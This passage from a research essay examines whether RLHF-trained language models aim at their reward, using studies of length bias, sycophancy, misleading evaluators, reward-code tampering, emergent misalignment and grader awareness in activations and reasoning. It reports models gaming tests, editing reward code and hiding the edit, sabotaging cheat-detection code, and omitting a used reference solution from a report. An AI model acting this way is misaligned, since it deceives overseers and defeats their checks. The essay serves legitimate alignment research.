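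The objection is reasonable about safety in familiar conditions but weaker about goals. A policy could aim at the whole penalized quantity, but that quantity still includes the score. The objection also applies less well to early stopping. When developers train without a penalty and stop after a set number of steps, every update has pushed the policy towards a higher score, and nothing in the objective has favoured staying close to the initial policy. Even an explicit penalty or cap normally limits only the average divergence over the training prompts, so a policy could still diverge by 10 nats on 1% of them.

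The best empirical support for the bounded correction reading comes from training without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with reinforcement learning in some runs and imitation of example answers in others. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had diverged less from the original model and lost less of their skill at other tasks. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in how much the language models forgot, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

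Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller divergence to learning from the model's own responses, whereas imitation moves the model towards whatever the examples contain. They tested this with a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers, and the result also stayed close to the starting model. A method that learned from fixed sets of good and bad answers moved the model further.

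They also proved a version of this for an idealized case. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, the number of possible responses is finite, and the set of available policies is convex (any mixture of two available policies is also available). Then, under some technical conditions, training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among the available policies that always earn the reward.

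The policy closest to the starting model that always earns the reward may still exploit its grader. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 30% of the time and an exploit 3% of the time, and the grader rewards both. The closest policy keeps the ten-to-one ratio of correct answers to exploits, so about 9% of its responses are exploits. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1 / 0.33) ≈ 1.1 nats. This policy fits the bounded correction reading exactly, even though it exploits the grader three times as often as the starting model does.

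The theorem also applies less well to ordinary RLHF. With graded scores, usually only one policy earns the maximum, so there are no equally good policies from which to choose the nearest. Real networks don't form a convex set of policies, either. Shenfeld and colleagues add that the behaviour of much larger models remains unknown.

### Training that drops the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for such models, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because learning long reasoning can move a model far from its starting point, whereas RLHF tries to align a model without moving it far. The system also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. According to Ackermann and colleagues,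 the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

This is consistent with *RL's Razor*, because the closest policy that solves a task can still be far from the original model if the task demands very different responses. Shenfeld and colleagues' main finding compares RL with imitation, and it doesn't imply a limit on how far long training can move a model.

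The effects of dropping the KL penalty have varied. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) reports that a model for reasoning about images learned faster without the penalty, but later got worse at reasoning and scored lower on general benchmarks. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the model tended to collapse in training without a penalty, and a penalty weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. That study also found reward hacking, such as responses that left the required reasoning section empty.

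Because these runs had no KL penalty, the penalty can't explain a policy's good behaviour. But their graders mostly check answers against known solutions, which makes them harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observe that verifiable rewards can sustain much longer optimization. When they trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing on a preference reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. A reasoning model that behaves well after long training without a KL penalty may therefore do so because its grader was accurate, whether or not the model aims at its score.

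### Experiments that would reduce the blur

Training at several values of β, including zero, and saving checkpoints along the way would show whether quality depends only on the divergence or also on the penalty. The same runs would directly test the bounded correction reading. In the exact solution, halving β doubles the shift in the log odds between an exploit and an ordinary response. If the shift grew much more than that, training would have done something besides this reweighting, perhaps by strengthening a habit across many similar responses. This test needs converged runs, because a run stopped early falls short of its optimum.

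Comparisons between training methods should match policies by proxy score, because different methods use very different amounts of KL divergence. For example, researchers could compare best-of-n with a trained policy that earns the same average proxy reward. If an exploit is common only in the trained policy, selecting high-scoring responses is not enough to explain it. Researchers could then check whether the exploit spread as a habit.

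Continuing past the peak removes the censoring if the gold standard remains reliable. But in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the gold-standard model gave high scores to the invented refusals, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against them. The researchers recognized the strategy by reading the policy's outputs, and it appeared consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. A run may therefore show no peak because the gold standard shares the proxy's weakness, so people also need to read samples of the output from a long run.

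New prompts test behaviour that the training objective leaves open. Prompts like those in training show whether the policy has learned something general, and other kinds of prompts show how far it carries over. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a model that had learned to fake its test results still did so in 53.6% of its responses when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Baldo and colleagues found that patterns favoured by their reward model spread to most responses and to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. A policy that chose its words only to raise its score would have no direct reason to change unscored text, so the spread to reasoning looks more like habit, although reasoning that drafts parts of the answer could pick up the same patterns. Reporting the divergence separately for each kind of prompt would also show whether a policy had changed completely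 on a few kinds and hardly at all on the rest.

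## Exploits that trained policies find, and how far they generalize

Policies trained with RLHF pad their answers, agree with users who are wrong, and argue persuasively for false claims. In a few experiments, models have even edited the code that computes their score. Each of these could be a fixed habit that training strengthened, or it could come from a policy that looks for whatever scores well. Three questions help to tell which:

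- Does the policy exploit flaws that training never rewarded it for exploiting?
- Does its behaviour change when the reward model changes?
- Does it act on the scoring process itself, for example by editing the scoring code?

A yes to any of these questions needs careful interpretation. A policy may exploit a new flaw only because it resembles one it has already exploited. Further training against a new reward model will change any policy, so a change suggests that the policy aims at reward only if it happens as soon as the policy learns about the new model. Tampering with the score is the clearest example of what Turner calls reward optimization, as opposed to specification gaming. But tampering can also develop from a habit, and an ordinary RLHF policy has no access to its reward model.

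### Longer answers

RLHF tends to make answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the gain in reward comes from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). They sorted answers into narrow bands by length and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within a band can't come from writing more, so they show how much of the total gain has another source.

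| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

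The last row of the table comes from policies whose reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language-model judges rated these policies about as highly as the ones trained on learned rewards. A bias toward long answers can explain at most part of this result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer on average than those of the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the policy lengthen its answers with useful description, since repetitive padding would have taken it further from the starting model.

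A policy trained on length alone receives no information about what people prefer, yet it did about as well as a normal RLHF policy. So a policy can succeed on these tasks without representing human preferences or the reward model's standards. But a policy that did seek high scores would probably have written long answers too. The WebGPT reward model, for example, offered little to exploit besides length. Within a batch of answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced its training data by length, its accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

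In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward model, with a length penalty that subtracted points for each token. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

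Reweighting could explain how a new exploit replaced the old one without the policy searching for it, because the researchers trained the policy under the new reward. The smaller of their two penalties subtracted 0.04 points per token, and β was 0.02. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, each token saved therefore multiplies an answer's odds by e² ≈ 7.4, if nothing else about its score changes. Leaving out a five-token expression of doubt would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Real training falls far short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a length penalty can directly favour confident answers, even if the policy cannot detect that its reward has changed.

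Developers can easily miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature, even if the tests include the true reward of every response. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out a shift. To detect one, developers have to optimize against the corrected reward and then measure several features of the new outputs, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user.

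### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text if the user claimed to have written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

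The preference data is part of the cause. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features and measured how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

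The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, so a policy could earn a high score by correcting people well. Agreement was most often rewarded on the hardest misconceptions, where the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

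Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of the user's mistakes over the course of reinforcement learning. With best-of-n sampling from an earlier model, answers repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and were less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning. These results fit the bounded correction reading, because reinforcement learning strengthened some existing tendencies and failed to remove others.

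How much human preferences favour flattery depends on context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three datasets, the preferred response was somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree varied with the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness, the subject and the instructions to labelers. So a policy that flatters some users and corrects others may look strategic even if it has only learned a context-dependent pattern from the data.

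In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated evaluations and trials with users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

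In this case a new reward produced new behaviour in a widely used product. But the change came through training, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, and didn't require the model to represent that ratings counted towards the reward. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so its account can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

### Answers that persuade without being correct

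Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for errors that people would miss, unlike flattery, which is often easy to notice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with proximal policy optimization. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models. Programs earned reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check code with a few simple tests.

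Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved more outputs after the models were trained, but correctness barely improved. The last two rows of the table cover only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
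| Increase in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming results bear more directly on whether a policy exploits flaws it was never rewarded for exploiting. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write.

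A simpler habit, writing programs that handle only simple inputs, could explain this. The tests used for the reward were easy, so training gave programs no reward for handling hard cases. The evaluators' tests were also easy, so a program that handles only simple inputs would pass both. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

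The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. The poor readability was probably a side effect rather than concealment. Nobody read the programs during training, and the reward depended only on whether they passed two tests, so confusing a reader could not have raised it. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the policies became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused much of the persuasion, as one would expect whether the policy had learned habits or an aim.

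### Flaws in current reward models

Reward models have improved since these experiments, but researchers still find flaws in them, using search methods that can be usefully compared with RLHF. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose features that might raise a reward model's score. Other models then rewrote responses to add or remove one feature at a time, and the reward model scored both versions. A language model then suggested variations on the most promising features for the next round. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model favoured it and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not.

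Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led a standard benchmark at the time. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up in a final test on new prompts. When users asked for opinions on politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with redundant spaces between the words. The search started from spelling errors and found this flaw after three rounds of variation. On prompts about made-up events, adding invented details to an answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred that version only 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that preferences like this one help explain the persuasive errors that Wen and colleagues found.

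This process actually searches for whatever scores well, comparing features and using their scores to refine its guesses. An RLHF policy is never given a score as input, and Wang and colleagues warn that the policy may never learn some of these biases, because the text involved can be very unlike anything the reference model produces. If a policy trained with this reward model started adding redundant spaces without ever having been rewarded for odd spacing, habit would be a poor explanation. Researchers can look for this kind of transfer by teaching a model about many flaws and training it to exploit only some of them, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did with 47 of 52 flaws in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

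In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They took the questions on which each model scored the correct option highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then scored the wrong answer above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time. All five also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

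The oldest of the five reward models favoured verbose answers, but several newer ones penalized them, even when the verbose answer was correct and the shorter one was wrong. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the old bias went too far. They largely corrected for length by removing one direction from the reward model's internal activations. This did not work for agreement with the user, because the direction for agreement also carried useful information. Users are sometimes right, and a reward model that ignored their suggestions would be less accurate when they are.

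Fein and colleagues did not test whether policies pick up these biases, but their results show that the reward for a habit can depend on the reward model. A policy that wrote at length would score higher with the oldest reward model and lower with some of the newer ones, while one that sounded certain would score higher with all five.

### Exploits that work on several reward models

A policy trained against one reward model may also score well with another without having learned to please graders in general. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for a simpler explanation. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then finetuned each version five times on the same preferences, producing 25 reward models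 per task and size.

On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. They disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of n responses, it rated its choice highest, models from the same pretrained version rated it somewhat lower, and models from other versions rated it lower still. Reinforcement learning also increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak, because each policy had become closely fitted to the particular reward model used to train it.

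Partly shared errors explain this pattern. A reward model's score can be treated as the sum of three independent parts: the response's real quality, an error shared with a second reward model, and an error of its own. If the parts are normally distributed with equal variance, each contributes an average of 1 point to a response that scores 3 points above average. The second reward model's score also includes the quality and the shared error, so its expected score for that response is 2 points above average, while the response's expected quality is only 1 point above average. Reward models with the same pretraining share more of their errors, so an exploit of one is more likely to work on another. This calculation assumes nothing about the policy's aims, and the same transfer occurs with best-of-n sampling from a fixed model.

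One defence is to train against several reward models and combine their scores. This helped, particularly when the reward models came from different pretrained versions. With the largest reward models, best-of-n sampling using the average score from such a group produced summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But some exploits worked on every member of the group. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format, but the policy used lists in roughly 50% of its responses after training against the group. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error.

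So an exploit that transfers to another grader is weak evidence that the policy aims to please graders in general, unless the graders have different flaws. An exploit that doesn't transfer is slightly better evidence of habit. But Eisenstein and colleagues didn't tell their policies that a different reward model would score them, so even a policy that aimed at its score would have had no reason to adapt.

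### From flattery to editing the reward code

The exploits described so far are all ways of writing an answer. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether learning minor exploits could lead a model to tamper with the scoring process. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious exploits. An early task rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to edit.

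The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. Turner cites a lower figure, 8 in about 33,000. A comparison model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Even on Turner's count, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both models tampered at the same rate, all eight cases would come from the trained model in only about one of 70,000 experiments.

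This result goes further than the chat exploits because the model tampered with the scoring process, which it had never been rewarded for doing. It is the best support in this group of studies for the idea that rewarding small exploits can produce something like an aim at reward. When the researchers trained the model to stop flattering users, it still tampered, but less often. The drop suggests that the two behaviours had a common cause.

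That cause could still be a broad habit. An earlier task had rewarded the model for editing a file that determined how its work would be judged, and the reward code was another such file. The tampering rate was also only 0.14% on the higher count. A competent model that reliably aimed at reward would probably tamper much more often, unless it missed the opportunity or was avoiding detection. The training was also artificial. As Wen and colleagues point out, the researchers designed the rewards to lead the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour and gave it hidden reasoning that made exploits easier. The experiment shows that such training can cause tampering, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF does.

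### When cheating spreads to other misbehaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They chose programming tasks that had been used to train real Claude models and whose tests a model could cheat. They also told their model about ways to cheat, either in documents it was trained on or in the prompt. The model then learned to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning.

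As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about hiding its own goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

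Some of this could serve an interest in reward. A model that wanted to keep earning reward by cheating would have a reason to weaken a tool that detects cheating. But helping an outsider with a harmful plan would not raise its score on programming tasks. A change in the model's self-image better explains why the behavior spread so widely. Much of the model's training text about people and AI systems that cheat describes them as dishonest in other ways too, so training that makes cheating more likely may also make the rest of that character more likely.

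The researchers tested this by changing how the training prompt described cheating. When a line in the prompt presented it as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The tests, their flaws and the reward for exploiting them were unchanged. If pursuit of reward had caused the wider misbehaviour, the new description should have made much less difference. The result fits a model that learned what kind of agent it was from how it interpreted its actions.

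It is harder to tell why the model cheated with the new line in the prompt. It may have done so because training had reinforced cheating, because it interpreted the line as permission, or because it expected the tests to reward cheating. This model also had information about ways to cheat its tests, whereas a chat policy usually has none about the quirks of its reward model.

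## Traces of the reward inside trained models and in their reasoning

Researchers can seldom tell from a policy's exploits why it uses them, so they have also looked for more direct signs of reward by inferring rewards from the policy's outputs, decoding its internal activity, and reading its written reasoning. These methods have found many signs that trained models have information about how developers grade them, but it is much harder to show that a model chooses its answers because of that information.

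### Rewards inferred from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had trained the models to be less toxic by using proximal policy optimization with a toxicity classifier as the reward model, so they could compare the reward they recovered with the one used in training.

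Their method takes pairs of texts. One is non-toxic, like the output of the trained policy, and the other is toxic, like the output of the model before reinforcement learning. It then searches for a reward that scores the non-toxic text higher, in the form

R̂(y) = w · h(y) + b

where h(y) is the list of numbers that represents text y inside the language model, and w and b are the weights to be learned. The researchers took h from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and kept it fixed.

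On 500 test sentences, the recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, both slightly better than the original reward model. The researchers then used the recovered rewards to train new policies. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
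|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After training on the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After training on the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The larger model's recovered reward was more accurate, but this result is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning had lowered that model's toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points (with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points), so its behaviour contained little trace of any reward.

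Some of that accuracy probably came from sources other than reinforcement learning. A language model that has read a lot of abusive text can represent toxicity without any reinforcement learning, and a larger model will usually represent it better. The training pairs also seem to have come from 1,500 labeled sentences rather than from the policy's own imperfect output, and Joselowitz and colleagues treated those sentences as perfect demonstrations. In that case, the recovered reward's information about toxicity came largely from the labels.

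A recovered reward that is more accurate than the original reward model can't have reproduced all of that model's mistakes. Overoptimization means exploiting those mistakes, so the most informative test would check whether the recovered reward overrates the same bad answers. Accuracy on clear cases of toxic and non-toxic text is weak evidence that it does.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

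Joselowitz and colleagues ran their search for 60 rounds and kept the reward model from each. Eight of the reward models for the smaller policy classified toxicity about equally well but scored text very differently. Some gave toxic sentences large negative scores, while others mainly gave high scores to non-toxic ones. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But the method doesn't show which version best describes what the policy aims at.

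Some of this freedom is harmless, such as the added constant and the common scale that the exact solution of the RLHF objective also leaves open. A more serious difficulty is that an observer sees only the policy's behaviour, which depends on both the reward and how the policy responds to it.

Suppose a reference model gives polite and rude replies equally often, and the trained policy is polite 90% of the time. Each row of the table explains this behaviour exactly.

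| Reward for polite reply | Reward for rude reply | How the policy responds to reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | Seeks high reward, with β = 1 |
| 0.22 | 0 | Seeks high reward, with β = 0.1 |
| 0 | 2.2 | Seeks low reward, with β = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores reward and follows a rule of being polite nine times in ten |

The data don't exclude the possibility that the policy seeks low reward, though nobody would seriously propose it. More observations of the same kind would not help, because the explanations in all four rows predict the same replies. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either, because reversing both the reward and the response to it adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation, and the fixed rule in the last row is at least as simple as the others.

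Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the policy seeks high reward. Joselowitz and colleagues treat their trained policy as an expert whose outputs demonstrate a hidden reward. That is a reasonable way to summarize behaviour, but it assumes part of what an investigation of the policy's goals would need to show. The method would return a reward even for a policy made of reinforced habits (the last row of the table).

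Even if the recovered reward R̂ were perfect, we could not use it to tell whether a policy values politeness or aims at a score that favours politeness. The two policies would behave differently only if their beliefs about the grader changed, and R̂ cannot represent those beliefs because it depends only on the text.

### Decoding signs of a grader from activations

Another approach is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to later layers. Anthropic has developed a tool called a natural language autoencoder that turns these activations into short English descriptions.

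Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8 applied this tool to tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. Researchers sampled activations at 50 random tokens from the model's own turns in each episode, and a Claude model judged whether each description was about a grader or a scoring rubric. Around 5% of the episodes showed signs of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned.

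They also looked for *exploitative* awareness, in which the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended, and found it in 0.5% of episodes. This figure includes episodes whose prompts referred to grading, where some attention to the grader is less surprising.

The 5% figure could be too low or too high. If 1% of the tokens in an episode carry signs of a grader, a sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Sampling more tokens would catch more of these signs but also raise the chance of a false alarm. If one mistaken description is enough to flag an episode, an error rate of one in a thousand per token would flag about 5% of episodes from false alarms alone. Anthropic had some evidence from earlier experiments that the tool's descriptions of these signs were not simply made up, but did not trust the method to give precise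 rates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains a more thorough study. The researchers used a somewhat different version of the model and focused on coding environments, which they split into two groups by how easily a model might exploit the language models grading its work. Awareness of graders was much more common in the higher-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there.

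They checked these results with *linear probes*, which measure how closely a model's activations line up with a chosen direction. For grader awareness, they used the difference between the activations at the end of a plain phrase about an assistant writing code and those at the end of a version that mentioned training and grading. Episodes that the first tool had flagged also scored higher on the probes. They also tried to find grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but this failed.

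Grader awareness in the higher-risk environments grew during training. A separate monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also recorded an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes. Most of the growth was in what the researchers called nominal awareness, where the model represents that a grader exists but shows no sign of gaming it.

We would expect this increase from the selection argument, since thinking about the grader is more useful where the grader can be fooled. But a model trained repeatedly in the same environments may also learn to recognize them. To connect the increase with overoptimization, researchers would have to measure awareness and a gold reward at the same checkpoints. If exploitative awareness began to grow just as the gold reward peaked, the two would be more likely to have a common cause.

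In one episode, a Mythos 5 agent worked on a programming task whose reference solution was still in the project's version history. The task did not forbid looking at it. In its written reasoning, the model recognized that the task was graded, used the reference solution, and described doing so as ordinary engineering. The tool described the activations at that point as reasoning that must look like good practice and not like matching the grader. The model's final report to the user did not mention the reference solution.

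The description, which seems to reveal a hidden motive, is a translation by another neural network that can make things up. Anthropic warns that such descriptions show only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about those concepts or acting on them.

### What happens when researchers suppress the awareness

To test whether grader awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic used *steering*, which adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the model's activations while it writes. The researchers made three directions representing being graded or exploiting a judge, and subtracted each in a sample of the higher-risk coding environments. As a control, they used a direction derived from two unrelated sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station. They kept the steering weak enough that output quality barely declined.

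They measured three habits in how the model presented its work:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common when the researchers suppressed grader awareness. The reward for the model's conduct in these environments also fell, most sharply under the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. The researchers found little change in the content of the solutions or how the model implemented them, and they did not measure other effects.

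This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as a result. It is also closer to RLHF than most evidence from coding, since language models judged how the agent behaved and presented its work, much as a learned reward model does. On the simplest version of the reinforced habits reading, these habits depend only on the kind of task, so weakening the model's representation of a grader should not have affected them.

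A more flexible version of that reading can explain the result. Habits depend on cues, and the sense of being in a graded environment could be one of them. A driver who slows down for a speed camera may be thinking about fines or may have stopped thinking about them years ago, and removing the camera would change the driving in both cases. Support for the operative objective reading would require the habits to weaken when the model came to believe that its grader disliked them.

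One of the steering directions has a further weakness because it comes from a phrase about using a *style* that exploits a language-model judge. Subtracting it may suppress a showy style directly, whatever the model represents about a judge. The direction from a phrase that mentions only a training environment and a grade doesn't have this problem, and subtracting it also reduced the habits.

The limited effect on the solutions could mean that most of what the model learned in training doesn't depend on awareness of a grader, just as habits or ordinary skills wouldn't. But the steering was deliberately weak, so enough of that awareness may have remained to support the rest of the behaviour.

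Anthropic also looked for grader awareness in records of the model's use inside the company and found little, so something about the training environments apparently brings it out. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three presentation habits became less common and the reward fell. Grader awareness declined only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also influence these habits. The researchers saw no sign that grader awareness was significantly damaging the model's alignment, but they had not directly tested whether it makes a model more inclined to exploit its tasks in general. They suggested testing this by artificially strengthening the awareness and checking whether exploitation increases.

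The researchers had earlier suppressed a related set of directions in Opus 4.8, which represent being tested or watched. The model then behaved somewhat worse in simulated scenarios: it deceived users more often without being prompted to, cooperated more with misuse, and left out more important facts. This looks like the lapse that the operative objective reading predicts when a policy believes no grader is present. However, Anthropic found that steering with unrelated directions also made behaviour worse, though by less, and that the steering had damaged the model's output quality. Part of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from removing its suspicion of a test.

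### Metagaming during o3's training

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it leaves a trace that people can read without special tools. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied o3's reasoning over a part of its training that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, before any safety or alignment training.

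In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. The researchers use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. For example, a model's reasoning might address whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. This counts as metagaming even if the reasoning is wrong or leaves open whether the model is in training, in an evaluation or in real use.

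They first measured a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model says it may be in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment evaluations, even though training included no alignment environments, and stayed at zero on capability evaluations. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation.

In a test where the model has a strong incentive to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also wrote about "reward" more often across environments and began to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. OpenAI found increases in more recent training runs too.

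The most informative comparison comes from a test of whether the model deliberately answers questions badly. The prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated and that its deployment will be blocked if it scores above a threshold or, in a second version, below it. Over training, the model reasoned more about being evaluated only in the version where a high score would block deployment. If it had just learned a fixed habit of remarking on evaluations, that reasoning should have increased in both versions.

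The result suggests that the reasoning responds to incentives, but it could also mean that the model had become better at noticing artificial situations. Such a model would comment more on an evaluation that penalizes good answers, because that is much stranger than penalizing bad ones.

The same difficulty affects the definition of metagaming. These scenarios were tests, so models that suspected a test were right. Whether a thought lies outside the story also depends on what the designers counted as part of it, which may not be clear from the prompt. A prompt with a bare computer, a single application and an oddly detailed list of requirements contains real evidence that it is artificial. Some of the increase in metagaming may therefore come from models getting better at recognizing artificial prompts, which is consistent with any reading of RLHF.

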